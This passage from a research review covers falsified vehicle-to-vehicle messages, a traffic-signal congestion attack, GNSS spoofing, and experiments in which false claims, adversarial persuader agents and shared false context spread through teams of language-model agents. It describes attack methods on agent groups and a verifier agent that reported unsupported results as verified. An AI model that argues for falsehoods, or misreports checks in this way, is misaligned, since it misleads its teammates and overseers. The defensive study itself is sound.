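| Data aimed at the braking and junction applications | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| All nine kinds together | 42 | 66 | 7 |

A collision counts as linked if either vehicle was following a speed command based on a falsified message at the time. The link does not prove that the message caused the collision.

Only falsified speeds clearly raised the number of collisions, from 66 in the run without false data to 105. If collisions were independent, the difference between two runs that each averaged 66 would have a standard deviation of 11 or 12. The increase of 39 is more than three times that. The other cases differed from the run without false data by less than one standard deviation, from six fewer collisions to ten more, so the small decreases are not evidence that false data made traffic safer. But collisions may not be independent, since one can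 lead to another, and each case was run only once, so we can't directly measure how much the totals vary by chance.

Even in the speed case, collisions directly linked to false data account for less than half of the increase. If all 17 linked collisions were additional, the other 22 additional collisions involved vehicles that were not following false data when they crashed. Some of these may be knock-on effects, and others may have occurred because a small early change in traffic altered which vehicles met later.

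The number of vehicles steered by false data was a poor predictor of collisions. In the flooding case, the attackers sent about twice as many messages as in most other cases and steered 69 of the 150 reacting vehicles, more than in any other case. Yet collisions did not increase, totaling 65. The combined case also produced no increase, probably because it divided the same 374 attackers among all the kinds of falsification, so only about a tenth of them would have falsified their speed.

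In one collision in the speed case, a stationary vehicle reported that it was travelling at 46.19 metres per second (about 166 km/h). The vehicle behind it was almost at a standstill, but its following application responded by requesting a speed of 18 metres per second. The vehicle accelerated and, two seconds later, hit the stationary one at 6.57 metres per second (about 24 km/h).

Gaber and colleagues recorded the indirect reaction, in which one vehicle's response set off another's, in the combined case. At 1,357.36 seconds, a stationary attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 metres per second squared. Vehicle A requested a speed of 1.16 metres per second in response and began to move. Vehicle B received A's truthful report of this movement 0.95 seconds after the false report, requested 2.79 metres per second, and also began to move from rest. B's requested speed was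 more than twice A's, so the response did not weaken as it passed from A to B. This single sequence shows that indirect reactions can occur, but not how common they are.

Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario and one set of random seeds, which limits how far their results apply to real traffic. Repeating all eleven cases with ten sets of seeds would be enough to measure how much the results vary by chance. Each run took three to four hours, so this would take about 16 days on one machine.

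The simulator's safe-following check was also switched off whenever an application was controlling a vehicle. This check normally stops a vehicle from driving into the one ahead, much as radar and automatic braking do in a real car. Its absence helps explain why a vehicle could accelerate into a stationary one directly ahead. It may also help explain the 66 collisions in the run without false data, or one for every 28 vehicles in an hour. The increase from 66 to 105 collisions is therefore better as evidence that false speeds are dangerous to vehicles without a working backup than as an estimate of how many extra crashes they would cause on a road.

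Message security was also off. This probably matters more for invented vehicles than for false speeds. With security on, an attacker would need valid credentials for each invented vehicle, but an authorised sender could still sign a message containing a false speed.

The 374 attackers sent separate false messages to whichever vehicles were in range. The experiment is therefore better evidence about many local errors, and the reactions that follow them, than about a single false message that misleads a large group at once.

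### False gaps in a line of cars

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely and coordinate their speeds by radio. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated a platoon of nine cars on a single-lane road one kilometre long. Each car received the positions and speeds of up to three cars ahead, used a standard traffic model to calculate an acceleration in response to each, and applied the lowest.

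The model gives the acceleration as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, a its maximum acceleration and s the gap to the car ahead. The gap it wants to keep, s\*, is

s\* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

Here s₀ is the minimum gap, T is the target time gap to the car ahead, b is a comfortable braking rate, and Δv is how much faster the car is going than the one ahead. Silwal and colleagues set v₀ to 10 metres per second, a to 0.73 and b to 1.67 metres per second squared, s₀ to 2 metres, and T to 1.5 seconds.

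When a car follows another and both travel at 9 metres per second, its desired gap is 2 + 9 × 1.5, or 15.5 metres, and its acceleration is zero at an actual gap of about 26 metres. Adding 80 metres to the perceived gap makes the last term in the formula almost vanish, so the car accelerates at about 0.24 metres per second squared towards its preferred speed of 10 metres per second. It gains on the car ahead by no more than 1 metre per second, so it takes at least about 26 seconds to close the real gap.

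In the simulation, the fifth car received false data that placed all three cars ahead 80 metres too far forward. It hit the fourth car 63 seconds into the run, 53 seconds after the false data began. When Silwal and colleagues instead made the cars ahead appear to the fifth car to be moving at a tenth of their true speed, it slowed down and there was no crash. The sixth car, which had received no false data, reached the 600-metre mark 3.87 seconds late on a journey that normally took about 75 seconds.

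Choosing the lowest of three accelerations protects a car if only one of the three reports falsely suggests that the road is clear, because the car then uses a lower acceleration based on a true report. It gave no protection here because the same error affected all three reports. The rule also lets a single false report of a slow or nearby vehicle make the car brake.

Silwal and colleagues conclude that attacks are more dangerous when they make a car speed up than when they make it slow down. Their model exaggerates the difference because it leaves out reaction time. In the model, the cars behind begin to slow as soon as the car ahead does, whereas a human driver needs time to respond to sudden braking. The six vehicles in the opening example brake hard with human drivers behind them, so the danger would be greater than the 3.87-second delay suggests.

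Silwal and colleagues also interfered with three cars at once. The fourth car detected the car ahead as 60 metres closer than it was, the fifth accelerated at a fixed rate set by the attacker, and the eighth could no longer detect anything in front. The fifth car hit the fourth after 25 seconds, and the eighth hit the seventh within five seconds. When they had made only the fifth car unable to detect the cars ahead, it took about 43 seconds to crash. The eighth car may have crashed sooner because the errors further ahead had already slowed the cars in front of it. But the trial combined false data with direct control of one car, so it does not isolate the effect of giving several cars false data at once.

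All these results describe a worst case in which the attacker has corrupted the car's own sensors as well as its radio messages. A car with working radar would have measured the true gap.

### One false vehicle at a set of traffic lights

A traffic signal can spread the effect of one false message much further, because every vehicle at the junction obeys it, including those without a radio. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined I-SIG, a signal-control system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Engineers had tested I-SIG at junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, where it reduced total vehicle delay by 26.6%.

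I-SIG uses messages from approaching vehicles to predict when each will arrive, then searches for the order and length of green lights that would minimize total delay. Using traffic simulations, Chen and colleagues found that false data from a single vehicle could increase total delay by as much as 68.1%. Since I-SIG normally reduces delay by 26.6%, an increase of that size would make delay 23.4% higher than it would be without the system.

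A compromise in the design allowed one vehicle among more than a hundred to have a large influence on the signal plan. The system had only a few seconds to calculate each plan on a small roadside computer, so its developers limited how far ahead it could plan. Because of that limit, it first looked for plans that left the fewest vehicles waiting beyond the planning period, and only then minimised delay. The last vehicle due to arrive could therefore largely determine the plan. If its reported arrival was false, the signals served a vehicle that was not coming while real ones waited.

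Even with a faster computer, I-SIG would be vulnerable to false reports. When fewer than 95% of vehicles have radios, it estimates where the others are from the data that equipped vehicles send, so a false report can distort its estimate of many vehicles that have sent nothing. Chen and colleagues tested this on a map of a real junction, using traffic counts from an hour of video. Queues in the left-turn lanes spilled over and blocked whole approaches, and 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

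These figures come from a search for the most damaging false data, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. Chen and colleagues assumed that the signature system worked correctly and that the attacker controlled a vehicle with valid credentials, which means the figures did not depend on weak message security.

The 2018 version of I-SIG that Chen and colleagues studied received its data by DSRC, an early short-range radio standard for vehicles. Under a rule from the US radio regulator, the FCC (2024), existing DSRC licences cannot extend beyond December 14, 2026, and 5GAA's *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025), an industry guide to the rule, confirms that DSRC operation must end on that date. Any US junction that still runs the 2018 version will need new radios. The newer standard, C-V2X, changes how messages travel but not how a signal controller uses them, so new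 radios alone would not correct the planning weakness. Chen and colleagues recommended more robust algorithms, more powerful roadside computers, and checks against sensors that the road operator controls.

### When the sender is wrong about its own position

An attacker can make a vehicle broadcast a false position without controlling its messages, by giving it a false location. Vehicles usually get their position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, and copy it into the messages they broadcast. Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, tested this dependence with a commercial on-board unit in a vehicle and a commercial roadside unit that received its messages.

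False satellite signals led the on-board unit to calculate a false position and speed, which it then broadcast as its own. Jiménez and colleagues tested this at three simulated speeds, up to 200 km/h, and the roadside unit accepted the data each time. The equipment raised no alarm, even though the reported motion was physically implausible. It included jumps in speed without normal acceleration or braking, and accelerations close to 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of a falling object and beyond what ordinary cars can do.

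As with a broken sensor, the vehicle can send the wrong position with a valid signature, and removing its credentials would not address the cause. The false signal can also reach every satellite receiver within range, so several vehicles might report false positions at the same time. Jiménez and colleagues used a single on-board unit and left experiments with several units to future work, so simultaneous false reports remain a prediction.

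The experiment was a controlled test. Its result concerns the data that the roadside unit accepted, and no vehicle braked or changed course because of that data. The simulations begin with a false message, and this test fills a gap in them by showing that real equipment will produce one.

Positions can also be wrong without an attacker. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), a summary of road trials, notes that tall buildings in dense cities can make satellite positions less accurate, and that some safety applications need a vehicle's position to within 1.5 metres. It recommends combining satellite data with other measurements, such as the vehicle's own speed.

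### From simulations to roads in 2026

A simulation can show that a false message can cause a collision and identify the rule that allowed it. It can also compare false messages that would be unsafe to test in traffic. Estimating how often such collisions would happen on roads requires realistic sensors, braking and human reactions. The simulations by Gaber and colleagues and by Silwal and colleagues each left out at least one of these. The estimate also requires a baseline that matches real accident rates, and 66 collisions an hour among 1,870 vehicles does not match them.

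Road trials provide some evidence of how people respond to warnings. In Wyoming, about 320 lorries, snowploughs and patrol vehicles received warnings on a tablet computer. USDOT reports that just over half of the drivers slowed down after a winter-weather alert, and that about 56% slowed down or left the road after a roadworks alert. In Columbus, Ohio, similar alerts raised compliance with school-zone speed limits from 18% to 56%. If drivers responded to a false warning at similar rates, many would ignore it, and the resulting slowdown would be smaller than in a simulation where every vehicle obeys. But the warnings in these trials were genuine, and a driver who can see a dry road may be less likely to believe a false report of ice. Drivers would have no such way to check a false report of a queue around a bend.

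Most V2X equipment now in cars only warns the driver, but this is beginning to change. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* describes more than two million cars built for Europe with direct radio communication over a range of up to 800 metres. These cars mainly display warnings, but with an optional driver-assistance system, a car can act as an agent by slowing down when it receives word of a queue that is not yet visible.

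Europe had about 2.5 million equipped vehicles and 3,000 roadside units by April 2026, according to a Toyota engineer quoted in Traffic Technology Today. Austria has roadside units throughout its motorways, and Germany's motorway operator has fitted more than 1,000 roadworks trailers with transmitters. China has built more infrastructure, with over 11,000 roadside units and full coverage in 20 cities, but few cars can use it. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) puts vehicle penetration at around 4% in 2025 and forecasts about 25% by 2030 if the government tightens its requirements.

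The United States is at an earlier stage. USDOT's national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, sets a target of equipping 20% of the National Highway System and a quarter of the junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. In 2026, the three sites in a $60 million federal programme were still showing that their systems were ready to operate. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports that the Texas and Utah sites held their demonstrations in July and August. The third site, in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Anthem, planned to hold its own later in the year.

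Because few vehicles are equipped, and fewer still brake in response to a message, one false broadcast can directly affect only a small part of the traffic around it. But low adoption increases the effect of a false message on a signal controller like I-SIG, which has to infer the position of every vehicle without a radio from the few that have one. When fewer vehicles report, each report has more influence on the controller's estimates. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate that 95% adoption would take 25 to 30 years.

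## Experiments in which language-model agents pass on errors

Unlike a vehicle's braking software, a language-model agent has no fixed rule for responding to a message, so it may restate, reinterpret or ignore the message's claims. Researchers test this by introducing an error into a group of agents working together and recording which agents repeat it or act on it.

### How one agent's output reaches another

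Software links language-model agents by copying text. It takes what one agent has written and inserts it into the input of another, next to that agent's own instructions and task. The receiving model processes all of this together, so an error arrives in the same form as a correct result. The *topology*, or pattern of who receives messages from whom, determines how many agents can read the error and how soon. Three patterns are common:

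- In a *chain*, a planner lists the requirements for a web shop, a designer turns them into a design, a programmer writes the code and a reviewer checks it. If the planner names the wrong payment service, two other agents build on the mistake before the reviewer sees it.
- In a *star*, a manager at the hub asks one outer agent, or worker, to find flights and another to find hotels. If the flight worker gets the date wrong, the hotel worker is affected only if the manager passes the date on. If the manager gets it wrong, both workers are affected at once.
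- In a *mesh*, three agents discuss a server fault in a group chat. All of them see a wrong diagnosis as soon as one posts it, and all of them see any correction.

### How far one false claim travels

Xie and colleagues placed one false claim in six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, CrewAI and LangGraph as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, with three or four agents each. The researchers counted an agent as adopting the claim only if its output used or relied on it, whereas the codeword trials behind the spread equations counted any repetition.

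In five frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents adopted it, and the share varied considerably between runs. The claim moved through the chains one agent at a time, while in the meshes it reached every agent within three messages.

Some of the teams with 100% adoption included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. In MetaGPT, the reviewer reads the requirements, the design and the code. If all three rely on the same false claim, they will be consistent on that claim, and a reviewer that only compares them will miss the error.

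Obedience may explain part of the adoption. Xie and colleagues put the claim in one agent's standing instructions, where developers set out an agent's role and which models learn to follow. An agent that repeats a notice from its own developer is doing what developers usually want. Obedience explains less about the other agents, which saw the claim only in a teammate's output.

A separate test suggests the claim's position mattered. When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim in an ordinary message rather than in the standing instructions, it rarely affected the team's finished work. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where it affected the work in 46.7% of runs. But other attacks that left the standing instructions alone succeeded in at least 76.7% of runs in every setting outside CrewAI, so a falsehood can spread without a developer's authority.

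In the two star frameworks, the claim's spread depended heavily on where it started. A claim that started at the hub reached all the agents. When it started at an outer agent, the adoption rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so either the outer agent often failed to use the claim itself or the count left that agent out. Either way, the hub seldom passed the claim on. A hub can therefore keep an outer agent's error from spreading, but nothing in these frameworks does the same for the hub's own errors.

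Later corrections left more work to undo. When the correction came at the second step, the team had already produced one round of work based on the claim. The average was 2.9 rounds when it came at the fourth step and 3.9 when it came at the sixth. Work done before a correction can only grow with delay, so these figures do not show whether agents accept a late correction.

Failures in which researchers planted no error suggest that agents often do not correct themselves even when they could. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on question-answering and programming tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or a tool flagged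 a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the team made a new plan based on the same belief as the old one. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

### Do fewer links protect a group?

Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents answering questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. They took 500 questions the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer changed. They then took 500 questions the group had answered wrongly and gave one agent the right answer. They repeated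 both tests with different numbers of links, from a chain to a fully connected network.

A wrong answer had up to 19% less influence in the chain than in the full network, but a right answer had 10.5% more influence in the full network than in the chain. Overall accuracy was highest with an intermediate number of links. The influence score gives less weight to agents with many links, so it probably understates the difference between sparse and dense networks.

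However, chains are sometimes less safe than other networks. When Shen and colleagues interfered with one agent's instructions in groups running the newer GPT-4o, accuracy fell by up to 11.8% in chains and trees. It fell by only 1.24% when a trained program chose the network's links separately for each question. Chains may do worse because they have no route around a faulty agent.

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker that keeps arguing for a wrong answer. Five ordinary agents and one attacker, all running GPT-4o-mini, discussed each question over ten rounds. In each round after the first, every agent read its neighbours' answers and reasons and could revise its own. The table gives the ordinary agents' accuracy in the last round, without and with an attacker in the group.

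| Arrangement | True-or-false facts | Common-sense questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, attacker at one end | 93.7% → 84.2% | 65.8% → 65.4% | 87.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 91.8% → 78.2% | 64.3% → 61.4% | 88.8% → 83.9% |
| Tree, attacker at the root | 92.6% → 75.0% | 62.9% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star, attacker at the hub | 92.9% → 66.8% | 66.7% → 53.5% | 89.4% → 84.8% |
| Mesh | 93.5% → 80.4% | 63.8% → 58.3% | 89.4% → 85.8% |

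Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected groups are more vulnerable. Their results for facts only partly support this, because the mesh has the most links but lost fewer points than the star or the tree. Their published network measures for the star also match a hub with its outer agents joined in a ring. That network has 10 links, compared with 15 in the mesh and 5 in the chain.

A better explanation may be how many agents read the attacker's messages and how much honest text they read alongside them. In this star, each of the five ordinary agents reads messages from the attacker and only two other agents, while in the mesh each reads messages from the attacker and four others. In the chain, only one agent reads the attacker's messages directly.

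The links between outer agents may also explain why the attacker's position mattered less than in Xie and colleagues' experiment. On common-sense questions, moving the attacker from the hub to the edge of the star raised final accuracy only from 53.5% to 55.5%. An attacker at the edge could reach its neighbours without going through the hub and had ten rounds to persuade them.

In mathematics, the attacker lowered every arrangement's score by 3.5 to 4.9 points. These losses are too similar to rank the arrangements, especially since each is an average of only three runs. The effect is smaller here, possibly because an agent can redo a calculation but has to rely on memory for a fact.

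In one exchange, an ordinary agent correctly said that the first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed. The attacker argued that this statement was misleading because it left out that energy changes form. By the fourth round, the ordinary agent had switched its answer to "false" and was giving the attacker's reason as its own. What the attacker said about energy was true, but it did not justify that answer.

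The model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy on facts fell from 78.0% to 28.6% in the chain and from 76.2% to 9.4% in the star, so even its best arrangement ended far below GPT-4o-mini's worst. When the attacker defended crude stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini groups stayed above 99% accuracy, while groups running Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 96% to around 70%. All these models are now old, and newer models were harder to mislead in Anthropic's experiment with lying informants, so current systems may not show losses of this size.

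### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

A group can also settle on a falsehood when no member is trying to deceive the others. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, asked groups of seven agents to judge 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had assessed. Each agent gave a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason. It then read the reports of two to six neighbours, and the process repeated until all agreed or ten rounds had passed. After each round, a formula combined each agent's verdict with those of its neighbours, weighted by confidence.

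More links made these groups faster and generally more accurate. The figures below are for the setting that usually worked best, in which an agent's own verdict counted three times as much as an equally confident neighbour's.

| Model | One agent alone | Two neighbours each | Six neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 75%, 5.8 rounds | 78%, 3.8 rounds |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 79%, 5.1 rounds | 85%, 3.4 rounds |
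| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 78%, 5.6 rounds | 83%, 3.2 rounds |

This is consistent with the results involving an attacker, because independent mistakes by honest agents tend to cancel out, as in Condorcet's majority vote, while an attacker pushes in the same direction every time.

However, denser groups also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence, which Han and colleagues call "wrong-but-sure" cascades. In one example, seven fully connected agents judged the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly called it false and three called it true, all with confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. Three rounds later, all seven called it true, with confidence between 0.71 and 0.80.

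The majority was right at the start, so the agents were not simply following it. The correct side also had more total confidence, 2.43 against 1.70, so applying the formula to the first verdicts would have left all four correct agents unchanged. They must have revised their verdicts after reading the others' reasons. The agents that believed the claim suggested that a frightened spider heads for the nearest cover, which might be a person. That explanation seems to have been more persuasive than the observation that spiders avoid people. Exchanging reasons exposed more agents to a weak argument in this case, although it should help a group escape an informational cascade.

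Han and colleagues also tested groups in which a hub made the final decision after receiving verdicts from two branches of agents running different models. A GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81% of the verdicts from GPT-3.5 agents but only 69% of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards similar reasoning. It could also arise without that bias, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Either way, a hub may make poor use of a better-informed agent that runs on a different model.

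### Lost messages and false ones

Extra links look much more valuable in a study of communication faults. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents working on 100 tasks, which included using websites, repairing software and doing office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.8-27B, in three arrangements:

- *Sequential*: a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
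- *Hierarchical*: a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- *Flat*: the same as the sequential arrangement, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

The flat arrangement is therefore a chain with a bypass rather than a mesh. With faults present, it completed 53.0% of tasks, while the sequential arrangement completed 3.3% and the hierarchical one completed 3.2%.

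The choice of faults accounts for some of this gap. Five of the six kinds of fault affected the message carrying the worker's evidence to the next agent, which is where the bypass helps. The flat arrangement's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of the others when this message was lost, and 41 to 42 points higher when its content was altered. The advantage was less than 0.7 points when a fault occurred before the worker had its evidence, because both routes then depended on the same missing or altered information.

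Strict scoring also lowered the success rates. In some tasks, a group failed if the evidence it received did not support its answer, even if the answer was right. This is reasonable for testing communication, but with a 3% success rate, the other 97% of runs did not necessarily end in wrong answers.

Even without a second route, agents sometimes recovered lost information by looking it up again. Zhou and colleagues studied 110 runs of website-administration tasks, under the sequential and hierarchical arrangements, in which DeepSeek agents lost a result partway through their search. In 82 of these runs the agents later obtained another table of results, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

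Changing the model fixed only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, whereas switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. In *NetSafe*, by contrast, the choice of model had a large effect. The kind of error may explain this difference, because being better at detecting false claims doesn't help a model when the message never arrived.

A second route affects lost and false messages differently. Suppose that each route independently loses 10% of its messages. Adding a second route cuts the chance that the receiver gets nothing from 10% to 1%. If each route instead falsifies 10% of its messages, adding a second route raises the chance that the receiver sees at least one false version from 10% to 19%. Both versions are false 1% of the time. In the other 18%, the receiver has one true version and one false one, and has to choose between them.

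Whether the second route helps against false messages therefore depends on how well the receiver chooses. In a small follow-up test by Zhou and colleagues, the flat arrangement succeeded in all 18 runs when the evidence was altered on one route. It succeeded in none of 18 when the evidence was altered on every route, which left the receiver no unaltered version to choose.

False and incomplete messages are also harder to notice than missing ones. When evidence failed to arrive at all, the system always registered a problem before the task failed. But 76.2% of failures caused by incomplete evidence gave no immediate sign of trouble, as did 26.3% of those caused by altered evidence. The flat arrangement mostly prevented failures that someone could have noticed anyway. In runs with full detection records, it cut the overall failure rate from about 95% to 32%, but unnoticed failures fell only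 from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs.

Results on extra links differ mainly because the errors begin in different places. An extra link helps when it brings in evidence that the error has not affected. In the work of Xie and colleagues and in *NetSafe*, the error begins inside an agent, so every link from that agent can spread it. In most of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the worker has correct evidence and the error occurs on one link, so another link from the same worker can still deliver the correct evidence.

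In the web-shop example, the reviewer could see that the planner had made a mistake if it had a link to the customer's original request. A link to the planner would only show it the wrong payment service sooner.

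## Experiments in which language-model agents share false context

An error that starts with one agent reaches the others only as that agent's claim. On a shared channel, however, several agents can read the same false text before they communicate with each other. The text then enters each agent's *context*, the material a model receives along with its task, and the group may have no agent with a reason to question it.

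### One false passage, three agents

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave false passages to agents that had no instructions to deceive one another. They tested three openly available models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) on three sets of questions. In the common-sense set, agents choose which of two options fills a gap in a sentence. In the moral set, they judge whether most people would consider an action ethical. The factual set requires several steps of reasoning, such as working out which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the false passage describes a cultural exchange between Vietnam and the country with code 856 that supposedly leads travellers to confuse dialling codes.

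A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. Irrelevant passages and empty filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points in all but one case, and a relevant true passage raised it, so the agents were not simply distracted by extra text. Becker and colleagues also rewrote each falsehood in different styles, such as a rumour, a hoax or a conspiracy theory, but style made little difference, changing the odds of an error by no more than about a third.

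Three copies of one model debated each question, and none, one, two or all three had read the same false passage. They spoke in a fixed order. Each agent saw the current draft answer and the recent messages, then either agreed or proposed an improvement. Becker and colleagues used two rules to determine the group's answer. Under *voting*, the agents stated final answers after three rounds and voted anonymously, with up to two more rounds to break a tie. Under what they call *consensus*, the group's answer was the last speaker's final answer, whether or not the others agreed.

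### Discussion or dilution?

A group of two uninformed agents and one misinformed agent will usually do better than the misinformed agent alone, even if discussion achieves nothing, because the uninformed agents can outvote it. Suppose that an uninformed agent is right 80% of the time and a misinformed one 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among the three is right about 74% of the time. A debate among them would therefore have to score above 74% to show that discussion corrected errors caused by the false passage.

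To measure the dilution, Becker and colleagues took the majority of three separate answers from the same model, supplying the false passage for as many answers as there were agents who received it in the debate. The table shows how many percentage points debate with voting scored above or below this majority answer.

| Questions | Model | One of three misinformed | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
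| Factual | Llama 3.3 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Factual | GLM-4.7 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| Factual | GPT-OSS | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| Moral | Llama 3.3 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| Moral | GLM-4.7 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| Moral | GPT-OSS | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| Common sense | Llama 3.3 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| Common sense | GLM-4.7 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| Common sense | GPT-OSS | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never reliably better than separate answers, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse under voting. Without debate, the other agents would have outvoted the misinformed one, but debate gave it a chance to persuade them. Two of the losses under voting remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, those of GPT-OSS on moral questions and Llama on common-sense questions. Under consensus, the loss on moral questions grew to between 15 and 20 points and remained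 significant for all three models.

Debate beat the comparison only when most of the agents were misinformed, by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus. The exception was Llama on common-sense questions, where debate trailed no matter how many agents had read the passage.

Discussion can help even when every agent in the group has read the same false passage. In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent opened with the intended wrong answer only 30% to 64% of the time. A fully misinformed group therefore probably often includes an agent that starts with the right answer, and discussion gives the others a chance to correct theirs.

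Debate only partly offset the effect of false passages. When every agent had read one, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single uninformed agent. Debate scored about the same as separate answers when no agent had read a false passage, but it used roughly ten times as much text.

### Why the misinformed agent mattered

The misinformed agent was not especially persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with it in the first round, the uninformed agent switched to the misinformed agent's answer in the next round in 10% to 32% of cases. When two uninformed agents disagreed, one switched to the other's answer in 26% to 71% of cases. Part of that gap arises because an uninformed agent that disagrees with another usually has the right answer. One round later, the difference was indistinguishable from noise.

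The misinformed agent differed from the others in how often it disagreed. It disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent, so it had many more chances to change a peer's answer. On average, each debate produced 0.17 to 0.53 switches towards the misinformed agent's answer and 0.03 to 0.15 towards an uninformed peer's.

Other agents also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when that agent spoke last in each round (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). One likely reason is that the next round starts from the last speaker's draft.

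In some of the debates, true context spread between agents more than false context did. On common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused 25% to 28% of the damage from misinforming all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and GLM-4.7 had no gap on those.

The better decision rule depended on how many agents were misinformed. With one misinformed agent, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on moral questions for every model, and on common-sense questions for GPT-OSS. Most of that difference came from debates where the misinformed agent spoke last, because under consensus the last speaker made the decision. With all three misinformed, consensus did about as well as voting or up to 9 points better, since the last speaker had at least read the whole exchange.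 A designer rarely knows in advance how many agents a falsehood will reach. If all of them read one feed, though, a falsehood is more likely to misinform all of them than just one, so voting is less likely to have an advantage.

Larger groups did not persuade most of their misinformed members to correct the error, and uninformed majorities won because they had more votes. In debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

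### A one-sentence warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be unreliable and telling the agent to check it against the task and its own knowledge. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning recovered up to 18 points under voting and up to 28 under consensus. Under voting, it clearly helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. When one agent was misinformed, the warning helped by 6 to 10 points, but only where the uninformed majority was not already determining the decision.

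A warning like this could also make agents distrust good information. When agents voted, accuracy with a true passage or no passage changed by −6 to +3 points, and no change was distinguishable from zero. But each test had only 98 to 148 questions, so it could easily have missed a real loss of a few points.

The other remedy was a verifier, an additional agent that read the debate and listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 to 8 points for two of the models. Becker and colleagues point out that its report arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. They also tested it only in groups with one misinformed agent, where the majority left fewer errors to correct, so the result is weak evidence about verifiers in groups where every agent has read the same falsehood.

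The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the passages used. Llama wrote them, and the debates used only those that the other two models had rated likely to mislead. On the moral and common-sense questions, the rejected passages did only a third to a seventh as much damage to a single agent. A real feed would contain both kinds, so the average false item would probably do less harm than the debates suggest. But Llama was the least effective writer of the three models. GLM-4.7 lost 29 points on common-sense questions after reading Llama's passages, but about 50 after reading its own or GPT-OSS's.

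Each group also consisted of copies of a single model, and all three models are weaker than the current leading models. These problems affect the comparison between debate and separate answers less than they affect the raw losses, because both conditions used the same passages and the same model.

### Traders that ignore the crowd

In a market, the most important shared information is often what other traders have done. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment first run on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with language models. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

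An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before learning its signal, the trader states whether it would buy, sell or stay out after a good signal and after a bad one. This shows whether the signal affects its decision.

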